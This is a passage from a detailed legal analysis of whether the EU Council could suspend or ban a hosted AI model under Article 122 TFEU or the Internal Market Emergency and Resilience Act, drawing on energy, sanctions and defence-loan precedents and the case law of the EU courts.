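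The safeguards in the price limit are less helpful to anyone who wants to restrict AI, because the Council was willing to limit prices only if doing so didn't threaten the gas supply. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission had to suspend the limit at any time if it endangered gas supplies, the flow of gas between member states or financial stability. The limit would also end automatically if the Commission declared a regional or EU-wide gas emergency.

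### The ban on transfers of Russian assets

The closest precedent for banning an AI model is *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, which the Council of the European Union adopted on 12 December 2025. It prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the assets and reserves of Russia's central bank. The ban also covers bodies that act on the bank's behalf or at its direction, such as the Russian National Wealth Fund. It applies to anyone subject to EU law who could make such a transfer, rather than to a specified class of companies. In practice, it affects banks and securities depositories, the institutions that hold financial assets for others. They must keep the cash that builds up on the Russian assets separate from their other funds. They also had to report their holdings to the Commission by 14 March 2026 and must update the information every three months.

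The regulation protects institutions that comply. Russia and the bodies covered by the ban cannot collect compensation in the EU for contracts that the ban disrupts. If they obtain a foreign judgment or arbitration award over the disruption, EU courts may not enforce it. Russia and these bodies may still ask a court to review whether an institution acted lawfully when it did not perform a contract.

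The ban has no fixed end date. It is meant to last until Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine, has paid enough reparations for reconstruction to proceed without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the regulation by the end of 2026 and every year after that, but the Council can wind the measures down only by amending the regulation. The regulation still describes the ban as temporary and reversible. That description fits an order to suspend a hosted AI model, which the provider can switch back on, better than an order to withdraw the model permanently.

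The Council's reasons are as relevant to AI as the ban itself, because it kept a resource from Russia based on what Russia would probably do with it. In the preamble, the Council first lists damage that had already occurred. Growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast for the median member state, and governments spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to soften the effect of high energy prices. The Council then argues that, because Russia's public finances had worsened, Russia would probably spend any additional money on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile activity in Europe, and that the resulting disruption would harm the EU's economy.

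The warning case rests on a similar prediction. But in 2025 the Council knew who the attacker was, and the preamble to its measure mentions airspace violations over nine member states in the preceding weeks, on top of years of economic losses. The Commission could make the same kind of argument in the warning case, but it could not point to a known attacker or to economic damage.

### From these precedents to an AI restriction

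The transfer ban and the gas price limit are the best precedents for an AI restriction because both forbid private firms to do something for a customer that they would otherwise do. The Council based both on Article 122(1) and gave economic reasons for each. An order to stop supplying a hosted model would have the same form. The treaty's wording does not rule out such an order, since it refers to "measures" without limiting them to payments, targets or levies.

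An AI suspension would be harder to reconcile with the purpose of earlier measures, most of which secured a supply or shared it out. Member states used less gas so that there would be enough for the winter, companies pooled their demand to get better offers, and the medical regulation is meant to increase the stock of vaccines and medicines. An AI suspension would do the opposite by taking a working service away from many customers, who would have to find another. The Council gave so much weight to maintaining supplies that it required the gas price limit to be suspended if they were at risk.

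In the damage case, the Council could answer that it was protecting the supply of other services. The agents are blocking card payments and delaying operations, and switching them off would end both problems. I find this argument convincing for an order to disconnect the agents from payment firms, because the benefit is direct and the loss is limited to the firms concerned. It is less convincing for a full suspension, because the Council would have to show that it had also considered the losses of customers whose agents work normally, and perhaps that nobody could tell which agents would fail next.

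The 2025 transfer ban was also less burdensome than an AI suspension would be. EU sanctions had immobilised the Russian central bank's assets since 2022, so the institutions holding them had already adapted. The ban also targeted the central bank of a state at war with a neighbour of the EU. An AI suspension would interrupt a running service overnight, affecting a private provider along with customers who had done nothing wrong. A court could therefore accept the transfer ban without having to accept an AI suspension.

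Other kinds of AI restriction have weaker precedents. A limit on computing power might resemble the duty in the October 2022 energy regulation to cut electricity consumption by at least 5% on average during peak hours. But that duty applied to member states, not companies, and it rationed a scarce good. Chips are not scarce in the damage or warning case. Permanent withdrawal from the market has no precedent under Article 122.

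### What an AI regulation might contain

Suppose that the failures in the damage case continue for two weeks and the Council decides to act. Its regulation would first have to define the forbidden act. It would be better to forbid making the named model available to users in the EU, "directly or indirectly", than to forbid only "placing the model on the market", because the model is already there. The word "indirectly", borrowed from the 2025 ban, would cover access through another company's software. The definition would also have to cover modified versions, or the provider could change a few settings and sell the model under a new name. The electricity revenue cap similarly required member states to prevent producers from evading it through related companies.

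An order to the provider alone might be enough if it complied at once. To be safe, the Council could address four groups.

| Addressee | What it would have to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Stop serving the model to users in the EU | It may have no staff or assets in the EU |
| Cloud hosts | Stop running the model for customers in the EU | They may not know which model a customer runs |
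| App stores | Stop offering apps that depend on the model | Installed apps stay on people's devices |
| Business users | Disconnect the model's agents from critical systems | They may not know that a supplier's software uses it |

Under the milder option in the damage case, the Council would address its order only to the hospitals and payment firms in the last group. This order would be the easiest to enforce, since national authorities already supervise both. The provider could still serve everyone else.

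The gas price limit exempted contracts concluded before it took effect. The same exemption would defeat an AI suspension, because the hospitals with malfunctioning agents already have contracts. The gas regulation also let traders make new deals to reduce or offset positions they already held, so that they could get out in an orderly way. A similar exemption would be more useful for AI. It could give a hospital a few days of supervised access to retrieve its records and hand over scheduled tasks to staff. The provider's engineers and independent investigators would need access for longer, since nobody can repair a fault without running the model. Any wider exemption, for instance for customers who have had no problems so far, would require some evidence that their agents were safe.

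Following the measures already described, the regulation could expire on a fixed date, like the gas price limit; last for renewable six-month periods, like the activated medical measures; or continue until certain conditions are met, like the transfer ban. For a software fault, I would set a short fixed term that ends earlier if independent evaluators confirm the repair. This condition would be harder to write than the one for gas, where the price limit could end automatically once the reference price stayed below €145 per megawatt-hour for three working days. There is no equivalent daily figure for an AI model's safety, so someone would have to judge whether the model was safe, and the provider would probably dispute an unfavourable decision. The Commission should also have a duty to lift the suspension if it does more harm than the fault, similar to the duty it had for the gas price limit.

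The October 2022 energy regulation, the gas price limit and the transfer ban contain no fines of their own. This may have mattered little for exchanges and banks, which depend on licences and deal with their supervisors constantly, but a foreign AI provider may have no such relationship with a European authority. The Council could require member states to introduce fines, but if some needed new legislation, as Ireland did for the energy measures, the fines might take effect only after the suspension had ended. The Council could instead try to let the Commission fine the provider directly. None of the three measures is a precedent for this, although the wording of Article 122 does not rule it out.

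The Council should also decide who bears the cost of compliance. A cloud host that shuts down a model might face claims from its customers for breach of contract. The transfer ban protects banks against claims by Russia and its state bodies, but protecting cloud hosts would mean blocking claims by ordinary European businesses. The Council could perhaps justify this for losses caused by obeying the order, but it would have no good reason to shield the provider from claims over the original fault.

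In the warning case, a two-stage regulation like the gas-saving rules would first require companies to prepare, and would suspend the model only after a later alert. The provider would have to show that it could cut off users in the EU within hours, and cloud hosts would have to report where the model runs. Grid operators might also have to check whether their own suppliers use it. The first stage would impose costs on companies before any damage occurred, but these would be much smaller than the cost of losing the model.

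### Where such a regulation would run out of reach

An EU regulation can cover a provider based outside the EU. The joint purchasing rules on Lexaris treated anyone who traded liquefied natural gas for delivery in the EU as a market participant, wherever they were based. An AI regulation could likewise define its scope by where the users are. The fossil-fuel levy, however, covered only companies resident in the EU for tax purposes and foreign companies with a fixed place of business there. A provider that served Europe entirely from abroad could escape a regulation drafted like the levy.

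Enforcing an order against a foreign company is a separate problem. In the preamble to the joint purchasing rules, the Council acknowledged that member states lacked enforcement powers over gas tankers owned by operators from outside the EU, and it excused states from responsibility for deliveries that failed for this reason. A large AI provider with many European customers would probably comply to keep them. If it refused, the authorities would have to enforce the order through cloud hosts, app stores and business users within their jurisdiction.

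Some individuals would still get around the order, for example by using a VPN. This would hardly matter in the damage case, because the harm comes from agents connected to hospitals and payment firms, which would have little reason to evade the ban. It matters much more in the warning case, where the suspension is meant to keep a capable model away from an attacker who may need only one account and may not be in Europe. The order would then mostly restrict people with no intention of attacking a power grid.

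An Article 122 measure would largely be unable to control training outside the EU. The medical supplies regulation allows the Commission to ask producers about their plants abroad, but not to direct what happens in them. Ordering a Californian company to stop a training run would go well beyond this. The Council could put pressure on a developer that wanted to sell in Europe by threatening to keep the finished model off the European market. But a sales ban would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during testing.

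Model weights that people have already downloaded pose a different problem, because the copies may well be inside the EU. The Council could forbid European platforms to distribute them, cloud hosts to run them and hospitals to use them. It could also prohibit private use, but the authorities would have no practical way to find a copy on someone's own computer. The Council similarly left privately agreed trades out of the gas price limit, partly because they would have been difficult to monitor, and asked two EU agencies to examine whether trading was shifting to them.

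It also made a significant shift of trading to exchanges outside the EU one of the factors in deciding whether to suspend the limit, according to the text on EUR-Lex. An AI regulation would need a similar check, because businesses that lost access to a hosted model might replace it with a downloaded one that no provider monitors or can switch off. If enough of them did so, suspending hosted models could leave Europe with less control over the danger than before.

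## Legal limits on Article 122: other treaty procedures, duration and fundamental rights

The Court of Justice could annul an AI suspension under Article 122 even if it responded to a genuine economic crisis and copied the form of earlier Council measures. The Court could find that the Council should have used another treaty article, that the suspension lasts too long or goes further than necessary, or that it violates the rights of the companies it binds. The choice of treaty article is the biggest problem, since the EU already regulates AI under Article 114 TFEU, its general power over the internal market.

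### How the Court chooses between legal bases

The Court decides whether Article 122 is the right legal basis for an act by looking at objective factors it can check, chiefly the act's aim and content. The Council therefore cannot settle the question by citing Article 122 in the preamble. If an act has several aims, the main one determines the legal basis.

An act with two inseparable and equally important aims needs two legal bases, unless their procedures are incompatible. In *Titanium Dioxide* (C-300/89, 1991), the Court annulled a directive on industrial waste that the Council had adopted after only consulting Parliament. The directive both protected the environment and evened out conditions of competition, and the Court held that it belonged under the internal market article, which gave Parliament more say. Articles 114 and 122 are at least as hard to combine, because Parliament is an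 equal legislator under Article 114 and has no role under Article 122. The Council therefore could not remove doubts about an AI regulation's legal basis by citing both.

Article 114 is a strong alternative to Article 122 because the Court has let the EU use it against dangerous products and practices. In *Germany v Council* (C-359/92, 1994), the Court accepted that the article's predecessor could support measures against a single product, not just general rules. In 2014, it upheld a power for the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in exceptional circumstances. In 2019, it rejected the Czech Republic's argument that the real purpose of a directive banning some semi-automatic firearms was to fight crime (C-482/17), since a law that removes obstacles to trade may also pursue public safety.

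The EU could therefore probably pass a law under Article 114 that banned a dangerous AI model or let the Commission suspend one. It would have to show that the law improved the internal market, which would be easy if only some EU countries had blocked the model.

### "Without prejudice to any other procedures"

Article 122(1) opens with "Without prejudice to any other procedures provided for in the Treaties". On the strictest reading, the Council cannot use the article for anything that a more specific provision covers. Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp defend a version of this reading in *From Security to Economics* (2025), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. They regard Article 122(1) as an exceptional provision that has to give way to more specific ones.

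The Council's lawyers took a softer line in their 2020 opinion on the pandemic recovery fund, arguing that the use of Article 122 must not "undermine or circumvent" other legal bases, as quoted in *Article 122 TFEU as a legal basis for energy emergency measures*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. *EU Excess Profits Tax Ultra Vires?*, an article in a tax law journal, goes further, disputing that Article 122(1) is subordinate to the treaty's tax provisions at all, though it acknowledges that most tax scholars think it is.

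The phrase only preserves the other procedures and does not require the Council to try them first. If it did, Article 122 would have almost no use, because other articles cover nearly every economic subject. The 2022 gas measures, for instance, could have fallen under the treaty's energy article. But if the phrase had no effect, the Council could leave Parliament out of any law with an economic purpose. The 1973 judgment in *Balkan-Import-Export* suggests a sensible middle position, because the Court accepted the emergency clause there only as an interim solution.

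For AI, this would allow the Council to issue an order for the weeks that it and Parliament need to pass a law, but not as a substitute for that law.

### How fast Parliament can act

In 2020, Parliament and the Council passed several laws in under three weeks. The table compares two of them, and a later law on ammunition production, with measures that the Council adopted alone under Article 122.

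| Act | Procedure | Proposed | Adopted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of EU regional funds for the pandemic (2020/460) | Ordinary | 13 March 2020 | 30 March 2020 | 17 |
| One-year delay of new rules on medical devices (2020/561) | Ordinary | 3 April 2020 | 23 April 2020 | 20 |
| SURE loans against unemployment (2020/672) | Article 122 | 2 April 2020 | 19 May 2020 | 47 |
| Gas savings (2022/1369) | Article 122 | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 |
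| Ammunition production (2023/1525) | Ordinary | 3 May 2023 | 20 July 2023 | 78 |
| SAFE defence loans (2025/1106) | Article 122 | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 |
| Ban on transfers of Russian central bank assets (2025/2600) | Article 122 | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 |

Article 122 is not reliably faster than procedures that involve Parliament. Parliament and the Council passed two pandemic laws in less than half the time the Council needed to adopt SURE under Article 122. One of those laws, on medical devices, is especially relevant because it concerned products and rested partly on Article 114.

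These examples, however, make the ordinary procedure look faster than it would be for a law restricting AI. The two laws of 2020 released money and postponed obligations, which hardly anyone opposed. A law against a particular AI model would hurt a company with many European customers, and members of Parliament would want to amend it. The ammunition law took eleven weeks even though Russia's war made it urgent.

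If payments were failing every day, as in the damage case, even 17 days would be too long to wait, and the Council would have a good argument for acting first. That argument is much weaker for an order the Council wants to keep in force for a year.

### The dispute over SAFE

The pending case on SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, should show how far the Council can rely on Article 122 when Parliament is available and willing to legislate. The Commission proposed the scheme on 19 March 2025. It offers member states up to €150 billion in long-term loans for joint defence purchases, and participation is voluntary, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*. The EU borrows the money on the capital markets and can pay it out until the end of 2030.

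In April, Parliament's legal affairs committee unanimously found that Article 122 "was not the appropriate legal basis", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, asked von der Leyen in a public letter to choose another article. The Commission did not change its proposal, and the Council adopted it on 27 May. In a closed meeting in June, the committee recommended going to court by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions (Eunews, 2025). Parliament announced its court action on 20 August, a day before the deadline.

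Parliament makes two arguments, which the Council's lawyers summarised for the member states in *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). It argues that SAFE pursues industrial policy in the defence sector, so the Council should have used Article 173 TFEU, the treaty's article on industry, under which Parliament and the Council legislate together. It also argues that the Council failed to explain its choice of legal basis adequately, which Article 296 TFEU requires it to do.

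The Council had until 7 November 2025 to lodge its defence. Pleadings usually stay confidential while a case is pending, but the regulation gives the Council's main reasons. It presents SAFE as an exceptional and temporary response to a threat to Europe's security. The loans are meant to reduce the economic effects of that threat by helping governments pay for urgent purchases.

Mattis Leson argues in detail against the Council in Verfassungsblog's *Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (2025). He accepts that the security situation is exceptional but denies that it came as a surprise, because American governments had been asking Europe to spend more on defence since Barack Obama's presidency. In his view, Article 122 is for sudden shocks, not problems that Europe has watched develop for years. He also thinks that Parliament would not have delayed SAFE much, because it had already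 helped to pass defence laws quickly and did not object to the scheme's substance.

The adoption times support Leson on the last point, since the ammunition law took only nine days longer than SAFE. His point about surprise is more debatable, because a foreseeable problem can still become urgent when an ally suddenly changes its policy. The scheme's design is probably the strongest point against the Council. A fund that pays out for more than five years and is meant to restructure an industry looks like ordinary industrial policy.

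A sudden AI failure would pass Leson's test more easily than SAFE does. But if the Court ruled for Parliament and held that Article 122 must give way whenever another article fits the content of a measure, an AI suspension could become harder to defend, because Article 114 fits it very well. If Parliament won only on its second argument, the Council would mainly have to write better preambles.

Parliament's legal challenge did not suspend the SAFE loans, and the Court can keep the effects of an annulled act in place to protect people who relied on it. The Council therefore took less risk with SAFE than it would by suspending an AI service, because the company could claim damages for having to switch the service off.

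### The challenges to the ban on Russian asset transfers

Hungary has challenged the 2025 transfer ban before the Court of Justice (C-186/26). Russia's central bank has challenged it before the General Court (T-150/26), the lower EU court that hears most cases brought by companies and other private parties.

Hungary's position is stronger than the central bank's because a member state can ask the Court to annul an EU act without showing that the act affects it. The central bank has to show that the ban concerns it directly and individually, although it can point out that the regulation names it. Leichsenring and Popp, who wrote before either case was registered, thought that Russia was very unlikely to win but that an outvoted member state might.

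Leichsenring and Popp argue that the ban is really a foreign policy sanction. The EU had already frozen the assets under sanctions rules that member states had to renew unanimously every six months, and Hungary had threatened to withhold its consent. The Council then adopted a nearly identical prohibition under Article 122 by qualified majority, against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union prevents the EU from using its other powers to bypass the procedures for foreign policy. They conclude that the Council did this, and that the link to Europe's economy is too indirect to change the ban's predominant purpose.

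In a reply under the post, Bruno Immanuel Striebel argues that the law is less clear. He writes that the Court has not yet interpreted Article 40 in its current form and has in the past allowed measures with foreign policy aims under other legal bases. The two authors accept the second point but answer that the predominant aim still determines the legal basis, and that an asset freeze is the standard instrument of sanctions.

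This seems to describe the test correctly, but the outcome is uncertain because the Council did give economic reasons backed by figures. If the Court accepts them, it will have approved a fairly long causal chain from a foreign threat to economic harm in Europe, which would help the Commission in the warning case. If Hungary wins on foreign policy grounds alone, the effect on AI would be small. A suspension in response to a software fault is unrelated to diplomacy, wherever the provider is based. A ban on all models from a rival country, or a measure punishing the United States for withdrawing a model, would be different because the treaties have separate procedures for sanctions and trade policy.

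### The energy levy in court

Energy companies have been fighting the 2022 levy on their surplus profits for years. The levy raised almost €29 billion for EU countries, and ExxonMobil is among the companies that challenged it in court, according to Reporter.gr's *Ενεργειακή κρίση*. Companies that sued the Council directly had trouble establishing standing, because they had to show that a general regulation affected them individually. Leson expected the EU courts to dismiss all such actions against Article 122 measures.

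Others went through national courts, which cannot annul an EU regulation but can ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid. In Ireland, Vermilion, which operates the Corrib gas field, challenged the national law implementing the levy. Mr Justice Michael Quinn agreed in July 2024 to refer the case, according to The Irish Times' *Corrib Gas operator’s challenge to windfall energy tax referred to EU court* (2024). Courts in Belgium and Italy also sent questions. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearings*, the Court scheduled a joint hearing for 9 June 2026, and the Irish companies contested both the regulation and the national law.

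EU tax measures normally need unanimity in the Council, but Advocate General Rantos's opinion of 22 October 2026 found that a qualified majority was enough because the levy did not harmonise national taxes, according to Teleborsa's *Corte Ue* (2026). Infobae's *El Abogado General de la UE avala el impuesto a los beneficios* (2026) reports that he also found the levy compatible with the right to property and the freedom to conduct a business, because any restrictions served the general interest, lasted for a limited time and affected only extraordinary income.

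The companies also complained that the levy applied to profits from before October 2022. Rantos replied that it did not apply to completed facts or change taxation permanently. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Podatek od nadzwyczajnych zysków firm paliwowych dopuszczalny tylko tymczasowo*, he added in one of his opinions that the levy met the conditions under which EU law exceptionally allows retroactive effect.

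In July, Rantos had already reached a similar conclusion about the cap on electricity revenues. Belgium had set its cap at €130 per megawatt-hour instead of the EU's €180, and its constitutional court asked, among other things, whether taking all revenue above the cap violated the right to property, according to OGEL's *Case C-467-24* (2026). Rantos found the lower Belgian cap lawful, according to Olivo's *Belgian Energy Revenue Cap Is Lawful, EU Court Adviser Says* (2026).

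taz's *Klage von Energiekonzernen* notes that the judges often follow such opinions. The date of the judgment was not known when he delivered the latest one. If they follow him, the Council will have clear authority for a temporary economic intervention that is costly for companies. His reasoning applies only partly to AI. The levy left companies with their normal profits, whereas a suspension would cut off all of a provider's European income from the model. The argument that a measure does not harmonise anything works for a temporary order against one model, but is hard to apply to a rule that decides which kinds of AI may be sold in Europe.

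### The broad and narrow readings

The Council's lawyers, whose 2020 opinion Cleary Gottlieb summarises, believe the Council has a "wide margin of discretion" over the kind of measure and its legal form. They also say the measure must be economic in nature, because Article 122 belongs to the treaty's chapter on economic policy. Verfassungsblog's *Solidarity on Solidarity Levies and a Choice of Energy Mix* (2023) calls Article 122(1) "a sound legal basis" for emergency action in energy markets. *Is the EU Contribution on Windfall Profits Based on the Right Treaty*, in the tax journal *Intertax*, likewise describes it as appropriate for the windfall profits levy.

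Supporters of the narrow reading see the wide discretion as the danger. Leson cites Ruffert's warning that Article 122 is turning into a general power, and wants the Court to steer the Commission back to using it restrictively. Lammers et al., in *The EU Solidarity Contribution*, doubt that the levy met all the formal requirements of Article 122(1) and suspect that it was disproportionate.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What the Court has decided |
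|---|---|---|---|
| Can the Council act if another article covers the subject? | No, the specific article takes priority | Yes, if it does not circumvent that article | It allowed interim action when the other procedure was too slow (1973) |
| Must the crisis be sudden? | Yes | No, serious economic difficulties are enough | Nothing for paragraph 1 |
| Must the measure be temporary? | Yes | The text sets no time limit | Assistance under paragraph 2 must be ad hoc (*Pringle*); nothing comparable for paragraph 1 |
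| How much discretion does the Council have? | Little, as this is an exception | A great deal | Wide discretion, under the 1957 version |

The Court has settled little, mostly about older versions of the clause or financial aid, and it has not adopted either side's reading. The first row matters most for an AI restriction, because a provider would need to prove only that the Council had time to use Article 114, not that Article 122 is always narrow.

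### Urgency, duration and proportionality

In practice, the urgency must last as long as the measure does, although the Court has not formally said so for the current text. A two-week outage justifies a quick order. To keep that order in force six months later, the Council would have to explain why Parliament still could not have voted, which would be difficult given how quickly legislation was adopted in 2020.

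Article 122 contains no time limit. The 2022 energy regulations all had end dates, as Leichsenring and Popp point out, but the Council had earlier used the clause's predecessors to adopt permanent rules on gas security in 2004 and oil stocks in 2006 and 2009. These rules give some support to the broad reading. However, they set out how member states should prepare for shortages, and no case required the Court to decide whether a permanent prohibition would also be lawful. Rantos, by contrast, treats the fact that the energy levy is temporary as one reason it is lawful.

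Every EU act must be proportionate. It must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its benefits. If a milder measure would work equally well, the Council has to choose it. Proportionality could be the hardest test for a full suspension in the damage case, because the milder option is to disconnect only the agents in hospitals and payment firms. To justify a full suspension, the Council would need evidence that the fault could spread to other users.

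A suspension must also do some good. In the warning case, the provider could argue that attackers would download an equally capable open-weight model instead. If independent tests confirmed that the two models were equally capable, a ban on the hosted one would be hard to justify. The objection would fail if the hosted model were clearly more dangerous than anything attackers could download, even though a few determined people might evade the ban.

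### The rights of companies

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU has the same legal force as the treaties. Its Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, including the freedom to choose one's contractual partners. Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Both rights can be limited, but any limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate.

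Article 17 of the Charter distinguishes taking property from controlling its use. The EU may take someone's property only in the public interest and for fair compensation. A suspended provider would still own its model and could sell access elsewhere, so a court would almost certainly treat the suspension as a control of use, which does not automatically require compensation. An order to delete the model's parameters, or to hand them over to a public body, would be much closer to a taking.

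The freedom to conduct a business gives only limited protection, because the Court has long accepted that public authorities may interfere with economic activity in many ways in the general interest. The provider would have a better case if the order were vague about the repairs required, or if the Commission could keep the suspension in place without looking at new evidence. In the dependence case, an order to keep serving European customers would interfere with the same freedom by forcing a company to continue contracts it wants to end. Such an order would be easier to defend if it covered a short transition period than if it had no end date.

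A regulation that names one company also raises the right to a hearing, which Article 41 of the Charter gives people before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. In sanctions cases, the Court accepts a first asset freeze without warning because the owner could otherwise move the money. An AI provider cannot frustrate a suspension like that, so the Council should give it at least a short opportunity to respond. A day might be enough in the damage case. Skipping the hearing would be a serious mistake in the warning case, where the provider disputes the evaluators' finding.

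Customers also have rights, since many would lose a tool they had paid for. That loss alone would be unlikely to stop the suspension, but it counts in the proportionality test. The Council would also have to treat comparable companies equally, so a rival offering a model with the same fault could expect a suspension too.

Foreign providers might also bring claims under the investment treaties that some member states have with countries outside the EU. Lammers et al. believe the energy levy may have violated the promise of fair and equitable treatment in such treaties. A tribunal could not lift an EU suspension, but it might order a member state to pay compensation for carrying it out.

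### How strictly the Court reviews the evidence

When a measure rests on complex economic or technical assessments, judges check only whether the institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. Such a measure fails the proportionality test only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

The Council must still be able to show that it considered the relevant facts. In *Spain v Council* (C-310/04, 2006), the Court annulled new rules on subsidies for cotton farmers because the Council had left certain labour costs out of its calculations and had not studied the effects on cotton-processing firms. The Court found that the Council had made its choice without the basic facts, but did not decide what the right subsidy was. It could also annul a suspension of an AI model if the Council had not examined how many hospitals or payment firms depended on it.

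*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002) is the most useful judgment for the warning case. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because resistance might spread to bacteria that infect people. The science was uncertain, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think there was an immediate risk. What is now the General Court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions may act before a danger has fully materialised, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and good scientific reasons if they disagree with their experts.

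A reproducible test of the AI model, reviewed by a second group of evaluators, could plausibly meet this standard, but a single demonstration that the provider had no chance to examine probably could not. *Pfizer* does not settle whether Article 122 can be triggered, though, because the Council banned the antibiotic under agricultural law, which did not require an economic crisis.

### When the Court would suspend the order

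A legal challenge does not stop an EU act from applying. The provider could ask the president of the General Court to suspend it until the court rules, but would have to show a plausible case and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm. The president would then weigh the provider's interests against those of the public.

Financial loss does not usually count as irreparable, because a court can award damages later. The main exception is a loss that threatens the company's survival. A large American provider that lost its European revenue from one model for six months would struggle to show this, while a small European company with a single product might succeed. Public safety would weigh heavily against both. The court's president refused Pfizer interim relief even though it was the only producer of the antibiotic.

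A provider named in the regulation could sue directly, avoiding the standing problem that the energy companies faced. Its customers could challenge the regulation through national courts. A national judge can temporarily suspend the national measures that carry out an EU act, under strict conditions similar to those the EU courts apply, but must refer the question of the act's validity to the Court of Justice.

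A final judgment is unlikely within six months. The Court still had not ruled on the energy levy four years after the Council adopted it. A faster procedure exists for urgent cases, but the suspension could easily expire before the Court rules. The provider might then win a declaration that the order was unlawful, but it could recover damages only if the Council had committed a sufficiently serious breach of the provider's rights.

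### A six-month suspension and an open-ended ban

A regulation that suspended one hosted model for six months after two weeks of payment failures would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, provided that the Council had heard the provider, considered milder options and allowed the suspension to end early. The regulation would address an identifiable fault and end on a fixed date, and the Council could defend its choice of Article 122 by pointing out that payments would have kept failing while Parliament debated a law. The Commission should propose any permanent rules under Article 114 at the same time. If it waited until the fifth month and then asked for an extension, it would give the provider its best argument against the regulation.

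The same order would be much more vulnerable in the warning case. Even if the judges accepted the risk assessment, the Council would have no economic damage to show, and it would have had more time to involve Parliament. It would be safer to order the provider to add safeguards and to suspend the model only if the provider refused or the safeguards failed.

An open-ended ban on a class of models, for example all models that can plan attacks on power grids, would probably be unlawful under Article 122. It would be a general rule about which products companies may sell in the internal market, which is the subject of Article 114. It would also cover models that had caused no harm, and the Council would have to justify treating a carefully secured model the same as a poorly secured one. Describing the ban as temporary, to last until the technology is safe, would not help much. The transfer ban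 also lasts until certain conditions are met, which is one of the things its critics object to.

If a class of models caused damage across Europe at once, the Council could still ban them all for a short period. It would need evidence that they all had the same fault, for example because they shared a component. Parliament and the Council would then have to decide under Article 114 whether to keep any of those models off the market permanently.

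## What counts as a crisis under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

IMERA is closer to what critics of Article 122 want, because Parliament and the Council passed it together, before any particular emergency. It also defines a crisis in detail, which makes it harder for the Council to argue that an AI incident qualifies.

The law is a response to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020, when governments closed borders and banned exports to other member states. EU legislators write in the preamble that such measures "were not always justified". The Commission lost several weeks because the EU had no contingency plan and it was unclear which national authorities to contact. Companies complained that they could not find out which restrictions applied where. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a "Single Market Emergency Instrument", which Parliament and the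 Council amended heavily, renamed and adopted in October 2024.

The choice of legal bases reflects this history. Besides Article 114, the legislators used Article 21 TFEU, on the right of EU citizens to move to and live in other member states, and Article 46, on the free movement of workers. Andreas Moberg, an EU lawyer at the University of Gothenburg, considers Article 21 revealing because only governments can create the obstacles it deals with. Moberg concludes in *Internal Market Emergency* (2025) that the internal market is the primary victim of an emergency under IMERA, and that the member states and their residents are secondary victims. An AI failure that killed patients in one country but did not affect trade between countries would not be an IMERA crisis.

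### The definition in Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) defines a crisis as an event that is "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" and extraordinary in its nature and scale. It can be natural or man-made, and it can happen inside or outside the EU. The event must have, or be able to have, a severe negative impact on the functioning of the internal market, and it must disrupt either supply chains or the free movement of goods, services and people.

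Most of this definition fits an AI incident. A software fault and a company's decision to withdraw a model are both man-made. The provider and its servers can be on another continent. The word "event" is more restrictive because it excludes slow developments. If European hospitals came to depend on one American model over five years, governments would have good reason to worry, but there would be no crisis under the Act until something happened to the model.

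In recital 7, the legislators give forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyber attacks as examples of crises, and explain that nobody knows what kind will come next. The Council of the EU's *Single market emergency instrument*, an overview of the law, also lists economic shocks and security concerns. If an attacker used an AI model to break into computers across Europe, the attack would clearly be covered. The agents in the damage case do similar harm without an attacker, but this difference should not matter because the recital only gives examples.

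The definition is badly drafted on whether a possible future disruption counts. The impact on the market may be in the future ("has or may have"), but the event must be one that "disrupts" movement or supply chains, in the present tense. On a literal reading, a danger that has not yet disrupted anything is not a crisis. Moberg treats the "and" between the two conditions as a typing error and reads the disruption as an effect of the impact, which would make it easier for a possible disruption to qualify. He acknowledges that this reading goes against the text and may be mistaken.

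### Can a danger that people have long warned of be "unexpected"?

Researchers, companies and governments have warned about dangerous AI for years, so a member state that opposed using IMERA could argue that no AI incident is unexpected.

Recital 7 largely answers this argument. Seismologists expect earthquakes in Italy and Greece, and security agencies constantly warn about cyber attacks, yet the legislators use both as examples. They add that exceptional and sudden events on an extraordinary scale are, by implication, "reasonably unexpected". On this view, only the timing, place and size of the particular event have to be unexpected, and the general risk can be well known.

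However, a recital cannot override the article it explains, and "unexpected" would be redundant if it covered every sudden event. The word probably still excludes events whose date is known in advance. If a provider announced in January that it would leave the European market in September, its departure would be neither sudden nor unexpected, even if it caused serious damage.

The dependence case is less clear-cut. The American directive of June 2026 showed that a model can be withdrawn overnight, and the Commission is preparing its blueprint for such a withdrawal, so an opponent could argue that the EU expects another one. But IMERA itself requires the Commission to simulate future crises, and it would make little sense if simulating an event barred the EU from using the law when that event occurred. The objection is stronger where the authorities ignored a specific warning. If evaluators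 had reported the exact fault in the hospital agents six months earlier, few people could honestly call the failure unexpected.

### Contingency planning

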